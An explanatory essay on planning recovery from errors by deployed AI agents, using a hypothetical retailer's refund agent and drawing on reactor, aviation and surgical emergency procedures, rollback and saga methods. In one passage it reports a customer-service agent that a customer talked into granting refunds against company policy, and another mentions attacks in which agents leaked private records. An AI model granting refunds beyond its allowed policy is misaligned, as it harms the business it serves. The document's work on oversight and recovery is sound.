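# Planning error recovery for AI systems before deployment

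## What a recovery plan fixes before deployment

A recovery plan for an AI system is a written agreement, made before deployment, about what people and programs will do when the system goes wrong. It specifies what counts as evidence of trouble, who will respond, and how the system will return to service. Software teams call such documents incident playbooks or rollback procedures, and chemical engineers call them emergency shutdown procedures. The plan usually involves both the developer, which builds and supplies the model, and the deployer, which uses the model in its own operations or products.

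A hypothetical clothing retailer processes refunds with an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. The agent reads a customer's request, finds the order, checks it against the refund policy and sends the money. It makes sixty refunds an hour, day and night, at an average of $50. Then an update to the customer database attaches some orders to the wrong accounts, and one refund in ten starts going to a stranger. Every payment goes through normally, so nothing triggers an alert. If the retailer learns of the problem from customer complaints two days later, it will have sent 288 payments, or $14,400, to the wrong people.

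A recovery rule is a written instruction that the retailer could have had ready. It has five parts:

| Part | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Trigger: the observable condition that sets the rule in motion | Within one hour, two refunds go to accounts whose holder, according to the bank, has a different name from the customer on the order |
| Action | Block the agent's payments; let it go on reading requests and putting them in a queue |
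| Actor: the person or program that acts | The payment program applies the block; the duty supervisor reviews it |
| Time limit | One minute for the block, thirty minutes for the review |
| Condition for return to service | An engineer has corrected the records, the agent has matched 100 test refunds to the right accounts, and the head of payments has approved the restart |

At six stray payments an hour, the second mismatch comes about twenty minutes after the update, and the loss stops near $100.

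Published rules for AI agents can lack some of these parts. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a small language for incident rules and tried it on agents that write code, operate computers or act in physical or simulated surroundings. Their sample rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The agent then checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and if so deletes the copy and looks for others. The system detected over 90% of incidents and remedied over 95%. But the rule has no field for an actor, because the agent that made the mistake also judges and repairs it. The rule also has no field for a time limit or a condition for return. The agent ends the task after the repair, and somebody else has to decide what happens next.

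### Errors, failures and ways back

An error is an incorrect system state that may lead to a failure, which is a departure from the service the system is supposed to provide. The refund agent holding a stranger's account number for an order is an error, and it leads to a failure when the money is sent. Engineers call the cause of the error, here the database update, a fault.

Many errors never become failures. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two definitions to AI agents and describes one that typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar while looking up a flight. The agent noticed the error at the next step and soon reopened the airline's page. This is self-recovery, in which a system resolves its own error by continuing, without outside help.

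Recovery is everything that people and programs do after an error to limit harm and restore acceptable service. Limiting harm and restoring service are separate jobs. Blocking the agent's payments protects the retailer's money but leaves customers with valid claims waiting. Computer security has separate terms for the two jobs. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "containment" for keeping an incident from spreading and "recovery" only for the return to normal operation. It also warns that a quick return can get in the way of a thorough investigation. If the retailer restores its database from a backup on Tuesday afternoon, refunds can resume, but the restore may erase the traces an engineer needs to find the cause.

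The system needs a safe state between the stop and the restart, meaning a condition in which people can leave it without adding to the harm. The refund agent has one, at least for a day or so, with payments blocked and requests held in a queue. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may have none, because both databases are then incomplete. The nearest term in automated driving is "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level possible.

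A system can return to normal operation from a safe state in several ways. Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint (a saved state from which work can resume), configuration or model version. The retailer could restore Monday night's copy of the customer database, which would correct the account numbers but not recover the money already sent to strangers. The payments need a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased, such as a second payment to the rightful customer. In fault-tolerant computing, however, "compensation" means using spare components to mask an error as it happens. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also discusses a practical aspect of rollback.

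In that 2026 paper, rollback is a procedure that the operator tests beforehand, and it covers the agent's memory, tool versions and settings as well as its prompt.

While the agent is out of service, a simpler system, an older model or a manual process takes over as the fallback. The retailer's fallback is a team of clerks who can handle twenty refunds an hour. Sixty requests come in every hour, so the queue grows by forty an hour, and the engineers have an afternoon, perhaps a night, to restore the agent.

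Prevention comes before recovery and takes different work. Testing the database update on a copy of the records would have prevented the refund error; the recovery rule is for cases where someone skipped the test or the test missed the problem. According to Xiao and colleagues, safety work on language-model agents has gone almost entirely into prevention. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, place reliability work before deployment, to prevent failures, and resilience work afterwards, to recover from them. This division is useful, but it can mislead a planner into putting off preparations for recovery. The clerks, the backup and the supervisor's right to stop payments all have to be in place before the first refund.

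### Four limits on planning ahead

One limit on a recovery plan is the workflow around the agent, which determines what can be undone. If a retailer's agent refunds the wrong person, that person may withdraw the money within the hour, and the plan can't recover it. The retailer can identify such steps in advance and control them more tightly, for instance by holding large refunds for a day.

What monitoring can detect also limits a recovery plan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how monitoring suffers when relevant signs are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems. In the refund case, the bank has the account holder's name, the retailer has the customer's, and the complaints desk hears of the problem two days later. The name check would miss some errors altogether. Digital Today, a technology news outlet, reports an IBM vice president's account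 of a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes what appears to be the same case. A customer persuaded the agent to give a refund and left a glowing review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely. Nothing in Amla's description suggests that the money went to the wrong accounts, so a check for mismatched names would not have caught the problem.

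The plan also settles who has the authority to act. The retailer can block payments because it controls the payment system. If the cause lies in the model, only the developer can repair it, and the developer may also restrict the model for its own reasons. Within the retailer, the night supervisor may be able to see the problem but lack the authority to stop it. The retailer can prevent this in the cases it has foreseen by defining pre-authorised actions, which a named person or program may take without asking anyone first.

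The last limit concerns premature intervention, which is a recovery action that someone takes before the evidence justifies its risk. Customers sometimes have refunds sent to a spouse's account, which produces the same mismatch as the error. If this happens at random in one refund in a hundred, about one hour in eight will contain two or more harmless mismatches, and the rule in the table will stop payments about three times a day when there is no error. Raising the trigger to four mismatches cuts the false stops to about one a fortnight, but lets through roughly two more stray payments when the error is real.

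Early intervention can also interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and desktop software, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them unaided. The agents ran on models that newer ones have since replaced, and the study did not test the effect of intervening. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) partly addresses that gap, reporting that intervention is likely to do more harm than good below a certain failure rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves open where to set the threshold for a warning, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown.

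An early statement of these limits came from Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They proposed to rate an AI system, before it fails, on four things that decide whether a human can step in on time:

- time delay, the order of magnitude of the time between the AI's output and its effect (seconds, minutes, hours);
- observability, from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can follow;
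- human attention, in hours of monitoring a day or, for systems without regular monitoring, the time between checks;
- correctability, from 0 to 5, which is high if operators can turn the AI off without disruption or a backup can take over quickly.

The refund agent would rate poorly on time delay, because a payment leaves in seconds, and fairly well on correctability, because of the clerks. The ratings cover the workflow and the monitoring evidence. They cover the other two limits less well, because an operator may be able to correct a system but lack permission to do so, and no scale measures the harm from a false alarm.

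### Where the practice comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from fault-tolerant computing, the design of computers that keep running when parts of them break. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on common terms for the field in 1980. The standard statement, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), separates fault prevention from fault tolerance and defines fault tolerance as error detection followed by recovery. According to the paper, a recovery technique works for the kinds of fault its designers assumed, and protection falls short when other kinds occur. Avižienis and colleagues also asked that recovery mechanisms be protected against the faults they handle. The refund rule meets this requirement because it takes the account holder's name from the bank. If it had read the name from the retailer's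 own database, the faulty update could have disabled the check along with the records.

Computer-security teams added the organisational side of recovery planning. When NIST published its 2012 guide, incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two. By the 2025 revision, recovery often took weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues no longer tried to put detailed technical instructions in a single document, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. The advice they kept resembles the parts of a recovery rule. An organisation should decide which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and set criteria for starting recovery and for declaring it over. Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, with some emergency workarounds due for removal within hours.

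Similar requirements were already law in hazardous industries. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, covers plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Its section on operating procedures, reproduced in a US Department of Energy handbook (DOE, 2004), requires employers to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign the shutdown to qualified operators, who must carry it out "in a safe and timely manner". Employers must also write down the steps for restarting. These requirements cover all five parts of a recovery rule, but they set no numerical time limit and require steps for restarting rather than a condition. Reactor control rooms and airline cockpits also have emergency procedures.

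These older practices don't fit AI agents perfectly. The same refund can be right or wrong depending on what the customer was promised, whereas a valve is either open or shut. Xiao and colleagues point to this dependence on context. They add that agents keep producing new plans that can fail in new ways, and that the side effects of agents' actions build up across several tools before anyone notices.

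### Too fixed and too open

Suppose the retailer adds a second rule that after any run of mismatches, the payment program restores the customer database from the previous night's copy. Some months later, a bank starts reporting surnames first, so every refund to that bank shows a mismatch. The database is correct, but the program restores the old copy anyway. This erases the changes customers made to their account details that morning, and their next refunds go to accounts they no longer use. The rule causes the failure it was meant to fix because its author considered only one cause of mismatches.

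Now suppose the plan has no rules, only an instruction for staff to take appropriate action if refunds look wrong. At 8 p.m. on Friday, the supervisor sees three odd payments. She doesn't know whether three is a lot or whether she is allowed to stop the agent, so she writes to her manager, who reads the message at 8 a.m. on Monday. At six stray payments an hour, the agent makes 360 in those 60 hours, totaling $18,000.

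*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind for people who have to apply a procedure. They can follow it when it no longer fits, or they can depart from it and make a mistake. The captain of an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 had followed his smoke checklists when they no longer fit the situation. Pressure to comply makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt, and in an emergency they may not have time. Giving people leeway without training leads to more failed improvisations. Dekker recommends developing people's skill at judging when a procedure fits, though he concedes that it is still unclear how to teach this.

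Nelson and colleagues make a more modest proposal. They call it "impossible to have detailed procedures for every possible situation" and recommend writing them for the most common incidents and for a few processes that people may need urgently. The retailer can reasonably decide which actions belong in such a procedure by how much harm a mistake would do. A block on payments delays some customers, and the supervisor can lift it in a minute, so a program can apply it on little evidence. Restoring the database erases a day's changes, so a person should look at the records first.

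## How detailed to make the plan: evidence from reactors, aircraft and surgery

Once the retailer has decided which actions need a procedure, it has to decide how much detail to give. Planners in older industries write emergency instructions in three forms. An event-based procedure is a list of steps for a named fault, so staff have to identify the fault before they can use it. A symptom-based procedure starts from readings that staff can observe and gives actions that make sense for any of the faults that could produce them. A goal-based guideline states what staff should protect, and in what order, and leaves the means to their judgement. The retailer could use all three:

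| Form | What staff must know first | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based | The cause | If a database update has attached orders to the wrong accounts, restore the previous night's copy and retest |
| Symptom-based | A reading | If two refunds in an hour go to mismatched names, block payments, whatever the cause |
| Goal-based | The situation as a whole | Keep money from going to strangers, then keep valid claims moving; the head of payments chooses how |

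The payment block in the retailer's plan is symptom-based. The rule that restored an old database after any run of mismatches went wrong because its author tied an event-based repair to a symptom with several possible causes.

### Why reactor operators stopped planning around single faults

*Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) reports that US utilities once built their emergency planning and training around single failures, such as a burst tube in a steam generator. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island didn't fit that pattern. A relief valve stuck open on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Water was escaping, yet the level in the pressuriser rose. The operators concluded that the reactor had too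 much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. A list of steps for a coolant leak could have helped them only after somebody recognised the leak.

Combinations of faults and human errors also turned out to be more common than the industry had believed. Plant owners therefore rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms. Operators monitor a few safety functions, such as core cooling and heat removal through the steam generators, and a colour shows how severe the problem with each one is. If heat removal is red and core cooling only yellow, they work on heat removal first, and they can start before they know what broke.

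These procedures are still very exact. Each step gives a reading to check and the expected result, and a second column lists what to do if the result is different. Many steps lead to another procedure, so the set forms a branching network.

Severe-accident guidelines take over when the core overheats beyond what the plant's designers allowed for. The US regulator and the industry were still developing this guidance in 1994. Mumaw and colleagues expected that it might be less prescriptive than the emergency procedures, and that operators would have less reliable data and face more uncertainty and stress. They also expected that the authority to decide might leave the control room, which would make staff more dependent on good communication. The two changes make sense together, because someone given a goal instead of a step has to weigh the side effects of each way to reach it, and the operator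 at the controls may not have the time or the specialist knowledge to do that. The goal-based line in the refund table names the head of payments for the same reason.

### What reactor crews had to work out for themselves

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored a test of how far crews could rely on symptom-based procedures in an emergency. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) put up to 11 crews from each of two plants, with four or five people per crew, through two emergencies on training simulators. The crews took part during their regular retraining, and each plant used its own variant of both emergencies. The researchers analysed videotapes of 38 runs, looking for anything the crews did that the procedures didn't require. They had designed the emergencies to be hard to diagnose, so the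 results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary ones.

The first emergency was a leak from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. Its early signs resembled those of an ordinary leak inside the containment building, and crews ended up following the instructions for that kind of leak. At the first plant, they eventually reached a step that required them to "try and identify and isolate the leakage", with no advice on how. All 11 crews got out the plant drawings. Eight found a single, specific explanation for all the signs, two believed they had two separate leaks, and one had only a general idea that the heat-removal system had a problem. One of the successful crews had missed the crucial alarm at the start. Its members closed off a pump seal they suspected, saw the pressure keep falling, and then found the alarm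 on the printout.

At the second plant, the procedures did include instructions for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews in the analysis had no authorised route to them. Six reached the branching step too early. The step depended on whether there was radiation in a neighbouring building, and none had appeared yet, so they answered no and moved on. When the radiation did appear, the rules gave them no grounds for going back. The other two crews had moved to a different procedure before reaching the branch. Three of the eight consulted the right instructions anyway.

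One crew at this plant got stuck in a loop between two procedures. Because pressure was rising, the crew had to move from the leak procedure to a second one, where they had to turn off pumps. Pressure then fell, so they had to restart the leak procedure and turn the pumps back on. The pumps were just keeping up with the leak, and the loop could have continued indefinitely. The crew's technical adviser worked out that if they left a pump off, pressure would be falling at the next check and they could reach the instructions for cooling the reactor down. An expert on the procedures later suggested a better way out, but it also meant departing from the literal text.

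In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, and a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked although its indicator showed it as closed. Crews saw pressure fall while the pressuriser level rose, as crews had at Three Mile Island fifteen years earlier. The procedures dealt mainly with the water supply and didn't help with the valve. At the first plant, five of the eight crews in the analysis worked out that they had this kind of leak.

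The same procedure included a caution that operators might need to start emergency injection, which pumps water into the reactor, "if conditions degrade". The researchers read this as leaving the decision to the crew, but most of the crews searched the text for an explicit criterion while conditions got worse. Six of the eight said afterwards that they thought they couldn't act until they met one. Only four had read the caution aloud when they came to it. A planner who wants staff to use discretion can't rely on a phrase like this to make that clear.

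At the second plant, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then had to return to the procedure they had been using before the loss. One step required them to close the valves they had just opened, which would have cut off the water again. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. Another step required emergency injection if pressure was below a set value. Pressure was below that value, but all seven crews that reached this step decided against injection because they thought their own cooling of the plant had caused the drop. Five were right, but the other two still had the leaking valve and needed the injection. One of these started it later on a different criterion, and the other hadn't recognised the leak when the session ended. Another crew made the opposite mistake. It started injection as soon as it saw that the pressuriser level had fallen below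 a written limit, although it had already stopped the leak. This risked losing the water supply a second time.

Roth and colleagues concede that crews who followed the procedures by rote would eventually have taken actions that prevented severe core damage, but they would have acted later. By then, the plant would have lost a large amount of coolant in the first emergency, and the level in the reactor vessel would have fallen below 40% in the version of the second where the water supply never came back. Good judgement saved time, but it wasn't reliable, since at least one crew in each of the four variants failed to find the source of the problem.

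How crews divided their work also mattered. Some split into two groups, one following the procedure and the other looking for the leak, while others switched between the two jobs. Over 16 runs of the first emergency, the crews that split reached the cooldown instructions in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the rest. The crews chose their own way of working, so better crews may have been more likely to split. Splitting also depended on the two groups telling each other what they were doing. In one run, the group looking for the leak had shut off a cooling loop that the other group needed for its next step, and the two groups had to sort this out.

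### Emergencies that fit a checklist and emergencies that don't

Airline crews also work from written emergency steps and practise them in simulators. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, looked at 107 reports of emergencies and other abnormal situations from a voluntary US reporting system. Of these, 22 were "textbook" emergencies, which usually involve a single malfunction that crews have practised heavily and that a good checklist covers. Crews handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well (86%), compared with 6 of the other 85 situations (7%).

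It's easy to read too much into this striking gap. People tend to file these reports when something has gone wrong, and Burian and colleagues warn that the numbers don't represent flying in general. The categories also overlap. A textbook emergency has a good checklist by definition, while a report could count as "not handled well" because of a problem with the checklist, even if the crew did nothing wrong. Textbook emergencies are also simpler and better practised, so we can't tell from the figures how much the checklist contributed.

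Training may widen the gap. Instructors often give crews one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before the crew lands. Crews rarely meet a simulated problem that has no checklist, or one where the warning light stays on after they finish the checklist.

A related study shows how written steps fail in the air. Burian, in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, observations of a similar number of pilots in simulators, and checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines. She compared what the writers of checklists seem to assume with what crews actually meet:

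| Writers assume that | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crews will pick the right checklist | In simulators, crews saw a low oil pressure alert and followed the list for low oil pressure, when the engine had stopped |
| A checklist exists | In 2000, a damaged sensor vane upset the captain's instruments on a Boeing 737 soon after takeoff, and the crew found no list that applied |
| Crews can find it | In 1980, a Saudi Arabian Airlines crew searched the "Abnormal" section for a cargo fire checklist that was in the "Emergency" section; all 301 people on board died |
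| There is time to finish it | The smoke and fire checklists on Swissair 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more; the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew noticed an odd smell |
| The steps will work | In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines 261 completed every relevant checklist and still had trouble with the horizontal stabiliser |
| Crews can think as clearly as usual | Pilots struggled to multiply landing distances by factors such as 1.725, and some instructors told them just to double the distance |

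Dekker used the Swissair flight, which crashed near Halifax, to illustrate the double bind. Its crew would probably have run out of time even if they had done every step perfectly.

Burian suggests that writers repair checklists by adding a cue that separates two similar faults, listing a checklist under more than one name, and stating what to do if the steps don't work. Burian also suggests adding points to a long smoke checklist at which the crew should abandon the list and concentrate on landing if the situation is out of control. This puts a goal-based instruction inside an event-based list. Finally, Burian recommends that ordinary airline pilots who had no part in writing a checklist try it out, because the people who wrote it know it too well to notice what is confusing.

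### Missed steps in the operating room

Surgery provides the best evidence for writing steps down. In a 2013 randomised trial by Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*). The teams had anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with someone playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). The crises included a severe allergic reaction, an air embolism (air in the bloodstream) and heavy bleeding followed by a chaotic heart rhythm (NEJM Clinician).

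Each team managed half of its crises with checklists and the other half from memory, assigned at random. 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* reports that two independent reviewers scored the videos. Teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, so a few weak teams can't account for the result. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient in such a crisis.

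The surgical study doesn't contradict the reactor study, because the teams needed different kinds of help. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, cites the US aviation regulator's definition of a checklist as "a physical aid used to overcome the limitations of human memory". The surgical teams needed that kind of aid because the crises were rare for any one clinician and the known critical steps were hard to remember under stress. The reactor crews had the text in front of them but needed a diagnosis that it didn't contain.

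Other simulations have had results similar to the surgical trial's. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) cites a study on a simulated surgical ward in which a written aid cut the share of critical steps that staff omitted from 33% to 10%. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (2021), a randomised trial that ran simulations in primary-care staff's own workplaces, found no significant effect. Many of those teams struggled to ventilate a patient with a bag and mask, and staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of instances. A checklist can remind staff to give an injection, but it won't help much if they can't use the injector. The paper adds that the earlier successes came from volunteers in simulated environments, who may not behave like staff at their usual place of work.

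### Violation or adaptation

People who manage dangerous systems disagree about how to view an operator's departure from a procedure. Some see it as a violation that training and discipline should prevent. Others see it as part of the operator's job, because no procedure fits every case.

One argument for compliance is that people write procedures with time and engineering analyses available, whereas a crew has to improvise while alarms are sounding. Stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, as Burian and colleagues explain, so a crew may settle on a diagnosis without noticing the evidence against it. In 1996, the flight engineer of a Boeing 727 dealt with an air-conditioning fault without consulting the checklist and opened a valve that the checklist required the crew to close. The cabin lost pressure, and the engineer, the captain and the lead flight attendant each briefly lost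 consciousness. On Alaska Airlines 261, the crew kept troubleshooting after reaching the end of the checklists, which appears to have made the aircraft harder to control. The two reactor crews that wrongly decided against injection are also evidence for compliance. Compliance would have been slow in the simulated reactor emergencies, but it would have protected the core.

The case for letting crews adapt a plan is that its writers can't foresee the order of events. They could easily have improved the reactor step that required crews to find a leak without explaining how. The branch that eight crews couldn't use would be much harder to fix, because whether a crew can reach it depends on how fast a tank fills compared with how fast people read. A crew that had closed the water valves as written would have followed the text but defeated its purpose. The user's guide to the Westinghouse guidelines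 behind these procedures allowed for this, telling operators to use some judgement so as not to undo a critical step. Strict enforcement can also make people afraid to use that judgement. One supervising operator agreed with the crew's technical adviser that injection would do no good, but worried about getting into trouble "by the letter of the law".

Roth and colleagues favour adaptation, though they say their results alone don't settle the matter. Their runs support a narrower conclusion, and the numbers are small. Crews judged well when they knew exactly why a step was wrong, as all eight did with the valves they had opened themselves. They did less well when a reading had several possible causes, as with the pressure drop, where two of seven were mistaken. Many crews were also careful when they departed from the text. They considered what the step was for, looked for signs that their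 explanation was wrong, and got a senior colleague's agreement. Before closing a valve on their own initiative, some checked whether they would need that system and whether they could reopen it. A planner can write such checks into the plan for staff to use when they depart from a step.

### What carries over to AI systems

None of these crews was supervising an AI system, so the evidence applies only by analogy. The symptom-based plan seems to transfer best. Reactor operators adopted it because they often had to act before they understood what had broken. The retailer's staff will often be in the same position, because they can see where a payment went without knowing why the agent sent it there.

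Event-based lists are the most likely to go out of date when the model changes. A valve will probably behave the same way next year, but an agent that runs on a new model may lose an old fault and acquire others. Steps written for an agent that repeats refunds when the bank is slow may then address a fault that no longer occurs. A block that depends on the bank's records should still work after the change, but the retailer has to check that the new version's normal behaviour doesn't trigger it. Airlines find even slow revision difficult. One pilot complained that new emergency steps for the stabiliser had appeared in flight-plan messages for at least five months, with no matching change in the operating manual. If the retailer changes models every few months, each rule needs a note of the version on which staff last tested it.

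The faster an AI system acts, the less its written recovery plan can leave to people. The faster reactor crews needed 33 minutes to reach the cooldown instructions. In that time, the refund agent would send about three stray payments, but an agent with the same error rate and 6,000 refunds an hour would send 330, worth $16,500. At that rate, a program has to apply the first block, and the written steps for people begin once payments have stopped. Software teams can also write some repairs in advance for a program to carry out. The program won't miss steps as surgical teams do, but it can still repair the wrong fault.

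The argument for relying on operators' judgement assumes that they know their system well. Reactor operators are licensed, retrain regularly and have colleagues in the room who can question a diagnosis. The retailer's night supervisor works alone and may meet her first real incident after months of quiet. Drills can narrow the gap, but a planner who gives her only goals expects more of her than some trained reactor crews managed. She needs a short list of actions she has already practised. The goal-based part of the plan should go to the head of payments and the engineers, who can look for the cause while she keeps the queue moving. The faster reactor crews divided their work in much the same way.

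Her list also needs an instruction in case it fails. If a refund goes out after the block, she should cut off the agent's access to the payment system altogether and call the engineer, whatever step she has reached.

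## Finding which actions can be undone

The supervisor's list of practised actions depends on what the retailer can undo, and for how long. The first step is therefore to make an inventory of every action the AI system can take and mark each one as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible. This inventory should be based on the system's access rather than its job description, because the system can do anything its passwords and keys allow.

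Suppose the retailer has given its refund agent more work. The agent now edits the file of instructions that the clerks use, changes customers' records, emails customers and pays refunds. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course partway through a task, supplies definitions for the classes. An action is reversible if a second action puts everything back exactly as it was. It is open to compensation if no exact inverse exists but a further action leads to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if there is no such action or if the cost is prohibitive. The retailer's list might look like this:

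| Action | Class | Way back | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the clerks' instructions | Reversible | Put back the saved version | Until a clerk acts on the new text |
| Change a customer's account number | Reversible | Put back the old number from the log | Until the next refund to that customer |
| Pay a refund over $200, which the payment program holds for a day | Reversible at first | Cancel the payment | 24 hours, then as for a small refund |
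| Pay a small refund | Open to compensation | Pay the right customer as well | No deadline for the second payment; perhaps an hour to get the first one back |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | None; a correction may help | None |
| Delete the customer database | Irreversible without a backup | Restore a backup that the agent can't delete | As long as the retailer keeps the backup |

The retailer can sometimes allow more time to cancel an action by delaying it. The name check takes about twenty minutes to catch the faulty database update, and in that time the agent sends about twenty emails. If the mail program holds each message for ten minutes, the supervisor can still cancel half of them. A thirty-minute hold would let the supervisor cancel all twenty, but customers would wait longer for every email.

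*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Under the third requirement, entering a wrong account number in the database is no longer reversible once the bank receives a payment order with that number on it.

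These judgements are harder than they look. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, the draft marked 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it, so the retailer should write down its reason next to each class.

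A single action sometimes needs several rows. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Firefox and Chromium, the software Google's Chrome is built on, restored text from a plain box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a formatted editor.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that has just read private records could pass them to an outsider in a request for a web page, even though fetching a page normally counts as reading. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A guard that watched for this pattern would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. The guard would also have asked nine more times over 1,209 ordinary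 runs. All the runs came from one model that is now old.

### What a rollback restores

A checkpoint of a software agent may contain its conversation so far, its notes, the files in its working folder and sometimes a copy of a database. The operator has to choose which checkpoint to restore, perhaps without an expert to say when the error began. A recent checkpoint may already contain the error, but restoring an older one loses more legitimate work.

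A database with three customers illustrates the drawback. The retailer saves a checkpoint at 9:00. At 9:10 the agent mistakenly writes account number 999 to two of the records, and at 9:30 two customers change their account numbers on the website.

| Customer | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:30 | After full rollback | After selective reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 111 | 999 | 999 | 111 | 111 |
| Ben | 222 | 222 | 250 | 222 | 250 |
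| Cho | 333 | 999 | 350 | 333 | 350 |

The full rollback corrects Ana's record but erases the changes that Ben and Cho made. The selective reversal uses a log of what the agent wrote. It restores an old number only if the record still contains the agent's number, so it corrects Ana's record and leaves the other two unchanged.

After the full rollback, the database matches the 9:00 checkpoint exactly, so an engineer who checks only for a match will think the repair worked. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in tests with files, databases and Git, a program that software teams use to record versions of their code. Restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight trials that included one. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In Git, the documented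 undo command removed a colleague's newer contribution from the recorded history and left the agent's in place. Rollback tests should therefore check both that the error is gone and that later legitimate work survives.

Even perfectly restoring the software does not reverse payments or unsend emails. If the retailer restores all its software to its 9:00 state, the agent also loses its record of a refund it paid at 9:15, so it may pay it again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports ten trials in which an agent was restored to a point before it made a payment. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten, and in none of ten runs without a restore.

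The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping the list of completed payments outside the checkpoint and having the payment program check it before each refund. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record later turns out to be wrong, staff can find the payments and emails that followed from it. Few designs go this far. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that previews which steps it will restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. Before rolling back, a supervisor would see that twelve payments and twelve emails will remain in effect.

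### Undoing a task step by step

Database researchers worked on partial undoing long before AI agents existed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with database tasks that run for hours or days. A database usually treats a task as one transaction, which either happens completely or leaves no trace, and it locks the records involved until the end. A long task therefore makes everyone else wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a chain of short transactions, which they called a saga, and giving each transaction T a compensating transaction C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

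- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything works;
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the task stops after step j.

In the second sequence, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Other people can use the records between steps, so a compensating transaction can't just restore an old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with airline seats. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings and a saga adds one, making 101. Three other passengers then book, making 104. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction should subtract one, leaving 103. Restoring the original 100 would erase three valid bookings.

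The retailer can treat a refund as a saga with three steps: mark the order as refunded, pay the customer and send a confirmation email. If the payment fails, the program removes the mark. If the email fails, the program should try sending it again, because reversing a correct payment would make matters worse. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. The email should come last because nothing can fully compensate for confirming a payment that never happened.

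The saga doesn't detect that a refund went to a stranger, because all three steps finish normally. Someone has to discover the mistake later and start the compensating payment from the log. The retailer also has to store its compensating programs where they survive the failure. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested keeping them in the database itself, which works after a crash but not after an agent has deleted the database.

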